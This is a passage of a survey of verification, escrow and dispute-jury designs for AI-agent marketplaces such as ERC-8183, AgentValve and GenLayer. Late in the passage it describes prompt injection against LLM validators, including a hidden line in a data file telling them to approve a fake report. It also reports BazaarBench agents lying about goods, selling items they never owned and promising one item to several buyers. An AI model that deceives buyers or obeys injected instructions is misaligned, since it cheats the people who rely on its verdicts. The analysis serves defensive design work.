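The validation registry was not part of the January launch. Live Bitcoin News reported that it was still undergoing technical due diligence and that users could not access it. Quicknode's table of contracts from 26 April 2026 lists it on test networks, where no real money is at stake, and marks it as pending on the main networks. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on a main network by 13 May. In July, 0G Labs (2026), the developer of another blockchain, announced that the official ERC-8004 code repository had added its contracts, but named only the identity and reputation registries.

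It is unclear whether anyone has deployed the validation registry on a main network since then, and there is no public evidence that clients rely on it. Developers have shown interest. In the forum thread on *ERC-8004*, the makers of AgentChain say that their protocol, which settles disputes with a game similar to opML's, fits the registry's interface. Their claim is about compatibility and doesn't show that any validations have been completed.

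Registrations have kept growing. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) cites a count of more than 550,000 agent identities by October.

### Recording how strong a check was

AgentReputation, a framework proposed by Chishti and colleagues, would store the information that an ERC-8004 verdict leaves out. Each check would produce a record of the agent, the task, the outcome, the time, the method and the method's strength. The framework ranks methods by how much they reveal and how hard they are to fool. An automated code scan ranks below running tests, which ranks below a review by experts who try to break the program. The record would also include any later disputes, reversals and penalties.

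AgentReputation keeps a separate history, called a reputation card, for each kind of task. Chishti and colleagues give the example of a client who wants a security audit of a contract that holds $10 million. Agent α has completed 500 debugging jobs, with a 92% success rate in automated tests. Agent β has completed only 50 debugging jobs but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. A single overall score would probably favour α. AgentReputation instead compares only β's 30 audits with α's ten security tasks, which only automated scanners have checked. It selects β, and would either reject α or demand a larger deposit from it.

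The framework is only a proposal, without an implementation or experiments. It depends on weighting past results by the strength of the check, but it doesn't define how to measure strength, which Chishti and colleagues list as an open problem. Ranking the checks isn't enough to determine whether an expert review should count as much as two automated tests or twenty. Each agent's history also becomes short when a market divides it by task. A success rate of 85% over 30 audits is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 94%, which is a wide range when $10 million is at stake.

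A dishonest verifier could also label a weak check as a strong one. Chishti and colleagues recommend random assignment of verifiers and independent cross-checks for important jobs. The current ERC-8004 would not support random assignment on its own, because the provider names the validator.

### Limiting what fake accounts can cost

AgentValve limits how much money honest clients can have at risk with a group of dishonest providers, however many accounts the group creates. It does this without identifying which reviewers are fake.

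The system represents trust as a network of one-way links, each with a monetary limit. Suppose a client trusts laboratory A for $30 and A trusts the chemistry provider for $10. The client can then pay the provider up to $10. If it pays the full $10, the money goes straight to the provider, but the contract reserves $10 of trust on each link so that no other payment can use it. If the client is satisfied, the contract releases the reservation and adds a direct link of $10 from the client to the provider. After a neutral report, it releases the reservation without adding a link. After a negative report, each link permanently loses $10, and the client does not get its money back.

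Any payment from an honest client to a dishonest provider must cross a link from an honest account to a dishonest one, so the total at risk at any moment cannot exceed the combined limits of those links. If two links of $10 each lead into a dishonest group, its members can together put at most $20 at risk, even if they declare millions of dollars of trust in one another.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a network of 1,055 accounts and 1,628 links, built from Ethereum transactions between January and August 2026. They marked five regions as dishonest and added up to 10,000 fake identities to each. The amount at risk stayed within the limits of the incoming links. Two simple policies, which granted trust in proportion to the number or value of positive ratings, would have put 10,000 times as much at risk. The test confirms that the program matches the proof, but it did not involve real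 fraudsters. The fake identities had no new links from honest accounts, which a real fraudster would try to get.

The protection also causes the system to refuse some payments. The researchers tried 100 payments of up to about $12 across the Ethereum-based network. Even with routes of up to ten links and up to eight routes per payment, the system accepted only half. The network had too little trust to carry 44 of the payments under any settings. In an artificial network with 8,192 accounts and six outgoing links each, the system accepted all 100 with the same settings, so it may work better in a larger, denser market.

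Admitting a payment over a direct link costs roughly $0.04 to $0.21 in transaction fees, not including the extra cost of feedback. These fees are acceptable for a ten-dollar experiment, but they are at least four times the price of a one-cent request.

Whoever sets up AgentValve chooses a few accounts, called TrustRoots, and gives them the first trust links. The proof assumes that these accounts are honest, so the market again depends on parties that everyone has to trust. A new provider can buy its first incoming link from a TrustRoot for a non-refundable fee equal to the link's limit. If the client reports the cheating, a provider that pays $10 for a $10 link and takes one $10 payment without doing the work only breaks even.

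Malicious buyers can also destroy trust between honest accounts by paying honest providers and then leaving negative reports. With routes of at most ten links, each dollar they pay can destroy up to $9 of that trust. A buyer can also tie up a route repeatedly by withholding each report until the deadline.

The most important assumption is that clients recognise bad work in time. If a client does not report by the deadline, the contract treats the result as neutral and restores the trust, so the provider can cheat again. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to the money at risk at one moment, not to total losses over time. A convincing but invented chemistry score would do more damage than a missed deadline, because the satisfied client would leave a positive report and add another $10 to what the provider can take next. To prevent this, the client would have to re-run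 some of the questions before reporting.

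## Escrow released by an appointed evaluator (Virtuals ACP and ERC-8183)

An ERC-8004 verdict is a record that moves no money unless another contract acts on it. In an evaluator escrow, one appointed party, the evaluator, gives a verdict that either releases the client's money to the provider or returns it to the client.

Virtuals Protocol, a platform where people create and co-own AI agents, runs an escrow of this kind, called the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP). As Mao and colleagues describe it, two agents first negotiate and sign an agreement. The payment and the finished work go into escrow, an evaluator agent judges whether the work meets the terms, and the contract then pays the provider or refunds the client. According to the documentation of Virtuals' command-line tool, *acp-cli*, providers advertise standard offerings, each with a price and a specification of what the client must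 supply and what the provider will deliver. The specification can be free text or a machine-readable format. A program could use such a format to check that a chemistry report contains a number labelled "score", but it could not check that the number is correct.

In *ERC-8183*, Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a general version of this escrow as an Ethereum standard. Their argument, according to Mao and colleagues, was that agents on Virtuals' platform had traded over $3 million without escrow or verification, though nobody has audited that figure. The standard dates from February 2026 and is still a draft. In April, Mao and colleagues found it in use only on Virtuals' platform. EtherWorld's *World Chain Adopts ERC-8183 as Commerce Layer for AI Agents* reports that a second blockchain has adopted it.

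### From creation to payment or refund

To order the $10 chemistry test, the client creates a job with a description, a deadline and the evaluator's account. The client can name the provider then or later, for example after collecting bids. The client and provider agree on a price, and the client pays it into the contract. The provider runs the test and submits a 32-byte reference, such as a hash of its report. The contract never receives the report, so the evaluator has to get it some other way. The evaluator then approves or rejects the work and can attach a hash of its reasons.

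A job is always in one of six states, three of which are final:

| State | Who can act | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Open | The client funds the job or cancels it | The job becomes Funded or Rejected |
| Funded | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job | The job becomes Submitted, or Rejected with a refund |
| Submitted | The evaluator approves or rejects the work | The job becomes Completed and the provider gets the money, or Rejected with a refund |
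| Funded or Submitted, after the deadline | Anyone triggers a refund | The job becomes Expired and the client gets the money back |

When the client pays, it must state the price it expects, and the contract rejects the payment if the price has changed. The standard's sample code omits this check, so a provider could raise the price just before the payment goes through, up to the amount the client has allowed the contract to withdraw.

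Rejection ends the job, even if the work needs only a small correction. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, a developer of another escrow system suggested letting a rejected job return to the Funded state, so that the provider could revise the work or another provider could try.

### Who appoints and pays the evaluator

The client appoints the evaluator when it creates the job, and nobody can change the choice afterwards. Job creation fails if the client doesn't name an evaluator. A client that doesn't want a third party can name itself. The evaluator can also be another smart contract, such as one that verifies a zero-knowledge proof.

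If the client is also the evaluator, it can download the chemistry report and then get its $10 back by rejecting the report or waiting for the deadline. This is an exception to Crapis and colleagues' argument that the provider is safe once it has started work because the client cannot take the money back alone. Virtuals' *ACP CLI* guide describes this arrangement, in which the contract holds the money until the client approves or rejects the result. In Google Cloud's customer story *Virtuals Protocol*, an evaluator agent instead judges the work as the final check on the deal.

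An independent evaluator that does nothing also hurts the provider, because the client gets a refund after the deadline even if the work was good. In the optimistic designs described earlier, the provider gets paid if nobody objects. One critic in the *ERC-8183* thread would prefer that default here too, since disputes should be rare in a healthy market. That would help a dishonest provider whenever nobody checks the work, but the refund rule helps a client who wants to keep the work without paying.

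The standard's text does not specify who pays the evaluator. In the sample code, the evaluator gets a percentage of the price, taken from the provider's payment, only if it approves the work. It therefore earns nothing for checking a fabricated report and rejecting it, and can collect every fee by approving reports unread. At a rate of 5%, the fee on the chemistry test would be $0.50, enough to re-run about 60 of the 1,000 questions, but the evaluator would earn more by re-running none.

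The contract's administrator sets this percentage and can change it after the client has paid. The sample code also lets the administrator replace the contract's program. Both sides must therefore trust the operator of any marketplace that uses the code unchanged.

### Four attacks on the evaluator

Mao and colleagues describe four ways to corrupt the verdict. A provider can bribe the evaluator privately to approve fabricated work. An attacker can register many evaluator identities so that the system is likely to pick one of them. The same operator can run both the provider and the evaluator. Finally, an attacker can watch for the transaction that assigns an evaluator and get its own transaction in first, so its evaluator receives the job.

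In the standard's simplest form, the client fixes the evaluator's account at the start, so nobody can substitute another evaluator at the last minute. Substitution becomes possible if that account belongs to a contract that assigns each job to a member of a pool. Registering many identities also helps an attacker only if there is a pool. Without one, a dishonest provider has to persuade the client to name the provider's preferred evaluator, perhaps by recommending an "independent" one in its offering.

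Mao and colleagues give no documented case of any of the four attacks. They rate collusion against escrows among the more speculative threats in their survey, and list only the protocol documents of Virtuals and ERC-8183 as direct support for it. But some of what the attacks would require already exists. ERC-8004 has large groups of suspected Sybil reviewers, and accounts that trade with themselves are common on x402.

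### When a bribe pays

With a 5% evaluator fee, an honest provider keeps $1.50 after spending $8 on the chemistry test. A provider that invents the results spends nothing on the work, so it keeps more than the honest provider if it pays any bribe b below $8.

The evaluator's decision depends on what it could lose. Let φ₁ be its fee for approving, φ₂ its fee for rejecting, and d the probability that someone exposes a false approval. Exposure costs the evaluator its stake E and future business worth V. Honesty pays at least as well as taking the bribe when

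d(E + V) ≥ b + φ₁ − φ₂.

With b = 8, φ₁ = 0.50 and φ₂ = 0, the right side is 8.50. If the chance of exposure is 10% and the evaluator can easily return under a new name, so that V = 0, it needs a stake of at least $85. The required stake changes as follows:

| Case | Stake needed |
|---|---|
| 10% chance of exposure | $85 |
| The evaluator also earns its fee for rejecting | $80 |
| 5% chance of exposure | $170 |
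| A false score is worth $100 in total to the provider | $990 |

ERC-8183 itself requires no stake and has no procedure for exposing a false approval, so the left side of the condition is zero unless the evaluator has a reputation to protect. Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and they recommend reputation or staking for high-value jobs.

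A stake big enough for one job can also be too small for several. Suppose an evaluator with an $85 stake takes bribes on 20 jobs at once, each with an independent 10% chance of exposure. It gains $170 in bribes and fees. There is an 88% chance that somebody exposes at least one false approval, but the evaluator can lose its stake only once, so its expected loss is about $75. A marketplace has to limit how many open jobs each stake can cover or raise the stake with every new job.

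### Random assignment, stakes and appeals

Several developers are building these protections on top of ERC-8183. In the forum thread on *ERC-8183*, one of them describes a contract that acts as the evaluator and assigns each job at random to a member of a pool, so neither the client nor the provider can choose who judges it. Members with larger stakes get more jobs, so an operator gains nothing by splitting one stake among many accounts. New members have to wait before they can receive jobs.

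But an operator that owns 30% of the pool's stake will judge about 30% of its own jobs. ERC-8183 does not require a stake from the provider, so the operator loses almost nothing when an honest evaluator rejects a fabricated report. If it fabricates every report, it collects $10 on 30% of them, including the evaluator's fee it pays itself. That averages $3 per job, twice the honest provider's $1.50, until its rejections drive clients away. A committee of five would reduce the share of jobs it can approve for itself to about 16%, as in VeriLLM, but somebody would have to pay five evaluators.

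The random draw must also be unpredictable, so that an attacker can't time its transactions to receive a particular job. Mao and colleagues recommend a verifiable random function, whose output nobody can predict but anyone can check afterwards.

Random assignment also leaves some verdicts to chance when honest evaluators disagree. ThoughtProof, which sells evaluation by several AI models, reports a small test in the thread on *ERC-8183*. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat each judged 50 clear-cut prompts and 50 borderline ones. They agreed on 49 of the clear-cut prompts but disagreed on ten of the borderline ones, where Claude was the most lenient. ThoughtProof chose the prompts, so the rate of disagreement in real jobs could be quite different. For a borderline chemistry report, though, the provider's payment could depend on which model the draw selects.

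Stakes have only been tested in a trial. Developers in the thread on *ERC-8183* ran a pool in which each evaluator deposited 100 VRT tokens, waited about a day and then became eligible for automatic assignment. The fee rules applied to both approvals and rejections, which removes the incentive to approve. However, the trial ran on a test network, and evaluators could get up to 1,000 free VRT per request from the developers' website. Since they had nothing to lose, the trial could show that the software worked, but not that a stake deters bribery.

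The pilot also showed that the standard gives an evaluator no way to say that it cannot judge a job, a gap that a developer points out in the discussion of *ERC-8183*. One evaluator rated its confidence in a job as "insufficient" and still approved the work. An evaluator must either give a verdict or let the deadline pass, and in the pilot's design it loses part of its stake if it misses the deadline.

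Stakes also work only if somebody finds the false approvals, and appeals are one way to do this. ERC-8183 has no appeal, but a contract acting as evaluator could hold back its decision while a larger panel, such as the juries in the next section, reviews the case. The review has to finish before the job's deadline, because anyone can trigger a refund after that. A client who lost the first round could therefore appeal just to delay the decision until a refund is available. A longer deadline helps, but it keeps the client's $10 locked for longer and delays the provider's payment. Even then, a client will appeal against fabricated work only if they suspect something is wrong.

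Mao and colleagues also suggest monitoring the blockchain for evaluators with unusual approval rates. This could expose an evaluator that approves everything, but it would probably miss one that judges 95 of 100 jobs honestly and takes bribes on the other five.

### A completed job with no customer

None of these defences matters if one operator is the client, provider and evaluator. The sample code doesn't stop one account from holding all three roles, so the self-trading described in the first section doesn't require a second account. The operator can submit any 32-byte string as its work. The sample code also allows jobs with a price of zero, which go straight from Open to Submitted.

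Crapis and colleagues recommend recording each completed job as a positive signal for the provider, for example in ERC-8004, and jobs like these would count too. No one has published a measurement of how often this happens under ERC-8183, but x402 shows what people do when self-dealing is cheap.

In x402, the buyer's program signs an authorisation to transfer the price in USDC. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the authorisation to the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

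*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, published in July 2026, identified x402 payments on Base from 17 September 2025 to 23 June 2026 by looking for USDC transfers that used a signed authorisation and came through one of 30 known facilitators. It found 136.7 million payments from 491,587 accounts, worth $44.1 million in total.

The researchers could not treat automation as a sign of fraud, because honest AI agents are automated too. An honest agent may pay the same tenth of a cent thousands of times, at regular intervals, from an account that shares its funder with hundreds of others. They therefore checked whether the money ever left the group of accounts linked to the buyer. If one account funds 100 buyers, all of them pay the same seller, and the seller sends its income back to the funder, the buyers have bought nothing from anyone outside the group.

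To find such circles, the researchers grouped accounts that shared an unusual funder or had suspiciously similar addresses. They then sorted the payments into three classes:

| Class | What the blockchain shows | Share of payments |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious | An account paid itself, or all the money stayed inside a closed group | 21.2% |
| Internal | Buyer and seller belong to the same linked group, but some money enters or leaves it | 63.8% |
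| Unattributed | The seller is outside the buyer's group, or the buyer belongs to no known group | 15.0% |

Only the fictitious payments count as proven fakes. Internal payments may be fake, or they may be transfers within a platform that manages accounts for many customers. Unattributed payments may also be fake, because the grouping would miss an operator that funds its accounts from unrelated sources.

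The study therefore gives a range for genuine trade instead of a single share. Fictitious payments made up 54% of the value, so at most 46%, or $20.3 million, could be genuine. That upper limit still includes the internal payments. The lower limit is $187,861, about 0.4% of the total, which is all the researchers could trace to a service listed in the main x402 catalogue. Much of the money between these two amounts went to sellers they could not name, some of whom may have sold something useful.

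The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 different payment accounts. Of these, 624 had ever received a payment and 249 had earned at least $10. When sent one request each, 474 of the 910 websites behind the listings replied with a working request for payment.

Faking the figures would have been cheap, because the facilitators covered the transaction fees. These came to about $355,583 for all 136.7 million payments, or a quarter of a cent each.

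More recent figures need the same caution. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Web4 Agent Economy*, counted 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth $639,049, from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers. They interpret these payments as a market for small, repeated services. Their method confirms that each payment went through a known facilitator, but it does not test whether buyer and seller were independent. There were about five sellers for every buyer, which would be odd in an ordinary market but could be explained by some operators paying many of their own accounts.

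A proof of payment thus shows only that money moved. To establish that an independent buyer wanted the work, a client would have to find out where the buyer's money came from and whether it later went back there. Even with nine months of blockchain data, the researchers could not explain nearly half of the value.

### Real buyers who do not look

A genuine buyer can also confirm a purchase without checking what arrived. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated second-hand markets in which AI agents bought and sold phones, cameras and other goods for their users. A deal counted as complete once both the buyer and the seller confirmed it. Buyers could inspect an item if they met the seller in person, but they didn't have to, and they could not inspect shipped items.

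The researchers first ran three markets for 30 simulated days, each with 100 agents using the same model. They then copied each market and let one of five models take over 20 of the agents for another week. These agents received either ordinary instructions, sales targets with deadlines, or orders to exploit other traders. Each combination of market, model and instructions ran once, for a total of 45 runs.

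The simulator kept its own record of each item's owner and condition, so the researchers could check the sellers' claims. A language model judged the failures that appeared only in the text, such as invented reviews. The audit covered deals in which the tested agents were the sellers. With ordinary instructions, 15.4% of agreed deals ended with both sides confirming completion even though the seller did not have the item or had overstated its condition. With instructions to exploit others, the share rose to 33.4%, and to 55.5% when GPT-5.4 was the seller. The percentages are of all agreed deals, including those that fell through, so the share among completed deals is at least as high.

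Cheating raised average earnings from $20 to $33 per agent per week, and most of the increase came from items the sellers had never owned. Even without malicious instructions, all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, and all did so more often under deadline pressure.

Since each combination ran only once, small differences between models may be due to chance. The study also covers goods rather than work. A client who orders an experiment cannot compare the report with a hidden inventory, and may never learn that the results were invented. But the client would make the same mistake as the study's buyer by approving the chemistry report because it arrived on time, had the right format and contained a believable score. Any re-run of the questions would have to happen before approval, because ERC-8183 has no way to reverse a completed job.

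## Disputes decided by a jury of models (GenLayer and the OKX marketplace)

A single evaluator, as in ERC-8183, can take a bribe or make a mistake. The halving game in opML avoids that problem, but only for computations that both sides can replay exactly. Neither helps much when a client complains that a report is invented or doesn't match a loosely worded order. Some marketplaces therefore have a panel of AI agents vote on such complaints.

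### Contesting a job on OKX

The cryptocurrency exchange OKX launched a beta version of a marketplace for agents on 30 June 2026. According to The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026), clients pay per call for standard services, while escrow contracts hold the money for complex work.

OKX (2026) defines three roles in its instructions for agents that use the marketplace. A User Agent posts the task and reviews the result, an Agent Service Provider does the work, and Evaluator Agents vote if the two disagree. Each evaluator publishes a commitment to its vote and then reveals the vote, so no evaluator can copy another's vote. A client who distrusts the $10 chemistry report would refuse it and open a dispute, and the vote would decide who gets the money.

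The client and provider negotiate in encrypted messages, which the evaluators cannot read unless one side shares them, so each side could share only the messages that help its case. A signed order whose hash is tied to the escrow payment, as in AgentMarket, would give the evaluators a text that neither side can change.

GenLayer's part in this process is unclear. The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact* names the company as a launch partner that supplies dispute-resolution infrastructure, but OKX gives the vote to its own Evaluator Agents. These might use GenLayer, pass difficult cases on to it, or work separately. It is also unclear when dispute resolution became available. OKX introduced its payment protocol in *Agents can now do real business, not just make payments*, which described escrow and dispute resolution as still "coming soon". By mid-July, Claude Code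 Marketplaces' *Okx Ai*, a directory entry for OKX's software, listed disputes, staking and registration as an evaluator among the software's functions.

OKX also backs a broader GenLayer project. The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026) reports that 27 companies launched Internet Court, an open standard that combines payment, escrow and dispute resolution, on 10 July.

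### From complaint to final verdict

GenLayer is a blockchain whose contracts can call language models and read web pages. If an escrow contract sent the chemistry dispute there, the case would run as follows:

1. The network picks five validators at random. GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism* gives this number and says that a project can choose a different one.
2. One validator, the leader, runs the contract with its own language model and proposes a verdict, such as a refund.
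3. The other validators run the contract too and submit encrypted votes. The leader then reveals its data and the decryption keys, and the validators reveal their votes.
4. If a majority agrees, the network accepts the verdict. Otherwise a new leader may try, or the case may end as "undetermined", and the escrow contract needs a rule for what happens to the $10.
5. Anyone can appeal within a set period by posting a bond. If nobody does, the verdict becomes permanent.

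Two models rarely write the same text, so the contract's developer has to define what counts as agreement. GenLayer offers exact matching, comparison by a language model, or custom code. Exact matching works for a one-word ruling but not for written reasons. With custom code, the developer could have validators check only whether the leader's verdict is reasonable. That saves work, but validators who start from the leader's answer might repeat its mistake.

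GenLayer's documents are inconsistent about who hears an appeal. The overview describes a new, larger set of validators. In *Appeals Process*, new validators join the original group and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they reopen it, a new leader proposes a verdict and the combined group votes on it. The number of validators doubles with each further round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. Appellants earn a reward if they succeed and may lose their bond if they fail.

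The figures for the size of GenLayer's whole validator pool, the price of a case and the time to a verdict are the company's own claims, made to the press. Unchained's *How GenLayer is building a court system for disputes between AI agents* reports a largest panel of 1,500 validators and verdicts within minutes. In Forbes Hrvatska's *AI agenti dobivaju vlastiti internetski sud*, Albert Castellana, chief executive of GenLayer Labs, says a verdict might cost only a few cents. GenLayer's *FAQ* gives neither a pool size nor a price.

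### The jury theorem

GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's jury theorem, which the French mathematician published in 1785. Suppose n jurors, an odd number, choose between two verdicts. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k jurors out of n. With five jurors and p = 0.8, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 20.5%, 41% and 32.8%, so the majority is right 94% of the time. If p is above one half, adding jurors brings P(n) closer to 100%. If p is below one half, adding jurors brings it closer to zero.

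The table shows what happens when the theorem's assumptions fail. In the two middle rows, the jurors all give the same verdict in a certain share of cases, as if they ran the same model, and vote independently in the rest. Each juror is still right 80% of the time.

| Jurors | Panel of 5 | Panel of 11 | Very large panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 80% of the time, independent | 94% | 99% | Nearly 100% |
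| Right 80%, same verdict in 30% of cases | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| Right 80%, same verdict in half of cases | 87% | 89% | 90% |
| Right 40%, independent | 32% | 25% | Nearly 0% |

The last row could describe a persuasive fake, such as an invented chemistry report that most models accept. A panel of five detects it 32% of the time and a panel of eleven only 25%, so a larger panel is less likely to reach the right verdict. If the first panel detects the fake, the provider can appeal to eleven new validators and win three times out of four.

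The bond makes this worse. A cheated client with a 25% chance of recovering $10 gains on average from appealing only if the bond is below $3.33, leaving aside any reward. For a cheating provider with a 75% chance of keeping the same $10, the limit is $30. A bond between those amounts would deter the client from appealing but not the provider.

GenLayer's two descriptions of appeals also imply different success rates. Suppose a first panel of five has approved the fake. Eleven new validators would correct this 25% of the time. If the original five keep their votes and six newcomers join them, the chance falls to about 11%, because at least three votes already favour the provider. For an ordinary mistake, with validators who are right 80% of the time, eleven new validators succeed in 99% of appeals and the mixed panel in 87%. The extra vote on whether to reopen the case could only lower the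 87% figure.

An average accuracy rate could hide all this. If one dispute in ten involves a persuasive fake and the rest are ordinary, panels of five are right in 88% of cases and panels of eleven in 91%, even though the larger panels approve more of the fakes. A provider that knows how to write a persuasive fake will use one in more than a tenth of its disputes.

### Different models, same mistake

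The advantage of a jury of models over a single model depends on how often its members make the same mistake. In the EvidenceNet experiments described earlier, both models accepted every set of evidence with planted defects, so a jury of the two would have been unanimously wrong about all of them. Both models come from OpenAI, though, so the experiments cannot show how often models from different companies make the same mistakes.

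ThoughtProof's small test used models from three companies. But when the models agreed on a borderline prompt, they could all have been right or all wrong, because such prompts have no agreed answer to check against. To measure shared errors, a test needs cases with known answers and a count of how often two models get the same case wrong.

GenLayer says its validators run diverse models. Operators choose which model their validator runs, according to a blog post by the crypto company DAIC, so some might use ChatGPT and others Llama or Claude. Random selection cannot make a panel diverse if most operators choose the same popular model. If three-quarters of them did, a panel of five would have a majority running that model about 90% of the time.

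A client also can't easily check which model a validator runs. Gensyn, which sells a competing service, argues in Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* that an ordinary AI verdict comes with no proof of which model produced it. The fingerprinting methods described earlier could identify an open model, but they require its weights, and a validator that uses ChatGPT doesn't have them. Gensyn's solution is to run a judging model in software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on all supported hardware, with a receipt that lets anyone repeat the judgement. This prevents a validator from secretly using a cheaper model, but everyone who repeats the judgement will also reproduce the judging model's mistakes.

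Penalties can reduce diversity further. According to GenLayer's FAQ, dishonest validators lose part of their stake, but on a question of judgement nobody has a correct answer to check their votes against. If the network treats votes against the final majority as dishonest, an operator does best by predicting how the others will vote, and the easiest way to do that is to run the same model as they do. A validator with a better model would then lose money whenever it spotted a fake that the others missed.

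### Reports written to persuade the judge

A provider that invents its results can put all its effort into the report. It can include plausible error bars, a table of failed attempts and a discussion of limitations, while an honest provider may submit only a score and a log. A model given only the two reports may well choose the invented one.

The provider can also hide instructions to the judges in the submitted work, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives the work and its own instructions as one stretch of text, and may mistake the first for the second. A chemistry report could contain a line, perhaps in a comment inside the data file, stating that an auditor has already confirmed the score and that validators should approve it. Every validator reads the same file, so an instruction that works on one popular model may win several votes. In the terms of the table, prompt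 injection lowers p and makes the votes less independent.

Encrypting the votes doesn't prevent this, because the validators never need to communicate. Random selection doesn't help much either, because the provider can test its report on the popular models before submitting it and keep rewriting until most of them approve. Testing takes a few model calls per draft. If each draft had an independent 10% chance of persuading a majority, twenty drafts would give the provider an 88% chance of finding one that works.

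Using different models helps to the extent that text that manipulates one model fails on the others. Contract developers can also tell validators to treat the whole submission as data and ignore any instructions in it. This lowers the risk, but the models still read the text, so it is safer to keep most of the provider's prose away from them.

### Narrower questions

The jury does not have to judge the whole report. GenLayer's FAQ notes that one contract can mix ordinary code with calls to language models, and much of the chemistry dispute needs only code. Before any model sees the case, the contract could

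- check that the 1,000 answers match the hash that the provider published before the dispute,
- check the signatures on receipts from the company that hosts the model,
- recompute the score from the answers with the agreed script, and
- compare 20 randomly chosen answers with a re-run by an independent verifier.

As calculated earlier, a sample of 20 would usually expose a provider that altered 130 answers, however polished the report is. The models would then be needed only for the remaining questions, such as whether "chemical reasoning" in the order covers questions that ask only for a melting point.

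The EvidenceNet results support this approach, since a rule-based checker caught the altered evidence that both models had accepted. But a checker like this can catch only defects that someone defined in advance.

Collecting evidence costs a contract money. At the earlier price of $8 for 1,000 questions, five cents pays for re-running six of them. If 130 of the 1,000 answers were altered, six questions chosen at random would include at least one altered answer only 57% of the time. The verdicts Castellana describes, at a few cents each, therefore rest mostly on documents. Someone has to pay separately for a re-run, most obviously the loser of the dispute.

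### When disputes are too cheap

Castellana presents the low price as an advantage, and for an honest client it is. But a jury's mistakes also make cheap disputes profitable for dishonest clients. A panel of five independent jurors, each right 80% of the time, wrongly rejects good work in 6% of cases. A client who contests every good $10 report would win back $0.58 per job on average, which is profitable if a dispute costs five cents. A bond of more than about $0.62, forfeited if the client loses, would make it unprofitable.

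A provider's stake has to allow for jury errors too. With c = 8 and R = 10, as in the first section, suppose every job goes to a panel of five that catches persuasive fakes 32% of the time and condemns good work 6% of the time. The condition p(q − f)(R + S) ≥ c then requires a stake of about $21. At that stake, an honest provider loses an average of $1.79 of its $2 profit per job to wrong verdicts. Larger panels protect honest providers better, even where they catch fewer persuasive fakes. A panel of eleven needs a stake of about $24 because it catches fewer fakes, but it condemns good work far less often, so the honest provider's average loss falls to $0.40 per job.

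Bribery becomes a concern again in a dispute over $10,000, the example Castellana gives. A provider could offer three of the five validators $3,000 each and still come out ahead, while their share of the few-cent fee is worth almost nothing. The client is protected because the provider has to find the validators before they vote and may also have to bribe others brought in by an appeal.

### Votes weighted by tokens

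Kleros and UMA settled disputes by human vote before GenLayer used models. Kleros draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and a larger stake makes selection more likely. UMA lets everyone who has staked its token vote, and weights their votes in proportion to their tokens. Both reward voters who side with the majority, on the theory that the truth is the easiest answer for strangers to agree on.

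That theory failed in a well-known case. Polymarket, a betting site, uses UMA to settle contested bets. In March 2025, according to Chainlink's *CResolver*, one UMA holder with 25% of the voting power forced a $7 million market to the wrong result, and Polymarket refused to refund the losers. The bet was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. CResolver is a hackathon project that would replace token votes with AI agents, so its account supports its own proposal.

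The holder of a quarter of the votes needed others on the same side to reach a majority. If everyone votes, more than two-thirds of the remaining votes, by weight, must be correct to outvote a dishonest quarter. Without such a bloc, just over half of all votes would be enough. A big holder also influences other voters, because anyone who expects the bloc to win earns more by voting with it.

GenLayer's random panels reduce such a holder's influence but do not eliminate it, because its validators also depend on stake, which token holders delegate to them. If one dishonest operator fills a quarter of the seats on average, it will hold a majority on a panel of five only 10% of the time, but it also benefits from honest validators' mistakes. If honest validators are right 80% of the time, each seat produces a correct vote with probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. A panel of five then approves the operator's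 fabricated work 32% of the time, compared with 6% if all the validators are honest. A panel of eleven approves it 25% of the time, so appeals help here. Once the operator's share exceeds 37.5%, a correct vote becomes less likely than a wrong one, and appeals work in the operator's favour.

Panels that agents can choose to join are easier to capture. A draft on the Ethereum Improvement Proposals site describes councils in which agents post a bond, submit a hash of their answer and later reveal the answer. The person who asks the question sets the number of agents and the size of the bond. If places go to whoever posts a bond first, a provider could take three of five places by posting three bonds, then get the bonds back after winning the vote.

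### The accuracy of real verdicts

GenLayer's FAQ and its descriptions of voting and appeals contain no accuracy figures. Real use has been limited. Forbes Hrvatska gives the example of Collective Memory, a social platform that pays people for photos, videos and live reports and uses GenLayer to assess disputed images. Judging a photo is different from judging an experiment, so even a good record there would be weak evidence that GenLayer can detect invented chemistry results.

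The share of verdicts that survive appeal does not measure accuracy. A client fooled by fake work never opens a dispute, and one who notices may decide the bond is too high. If the larger panel repeats the smaller one's mistake, the wrong verdict is recorded as confirmed.

A useful test would give validators jobs of known quality, some honest and some fabricated, without telling them which is which. It would report wrongly approved fakes separately from wrongly rejected good work, and publish each validator's vote and model so that outsiders could measure how often validators err on the same jobs. The fabricated reports should come from people who are paid when they fool the panel, because fakes made without that effort are too easy to catch. The test would also have to be fairly large, because even a panel that caught all of 300 independent fakes could still have a true miss rate as high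 as about 1%.

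## Paying for measured progress in open research contests

A jury can reject an invented report, but genuine work may still be worth nothing to the client. For some research problems, the client can avoid later disputes about value by choosing a score in advance and paying only for improvements to it. *Who Moved the Frontier?* (Zanolini and Le, 2026) examines how such a contest should divide its money.

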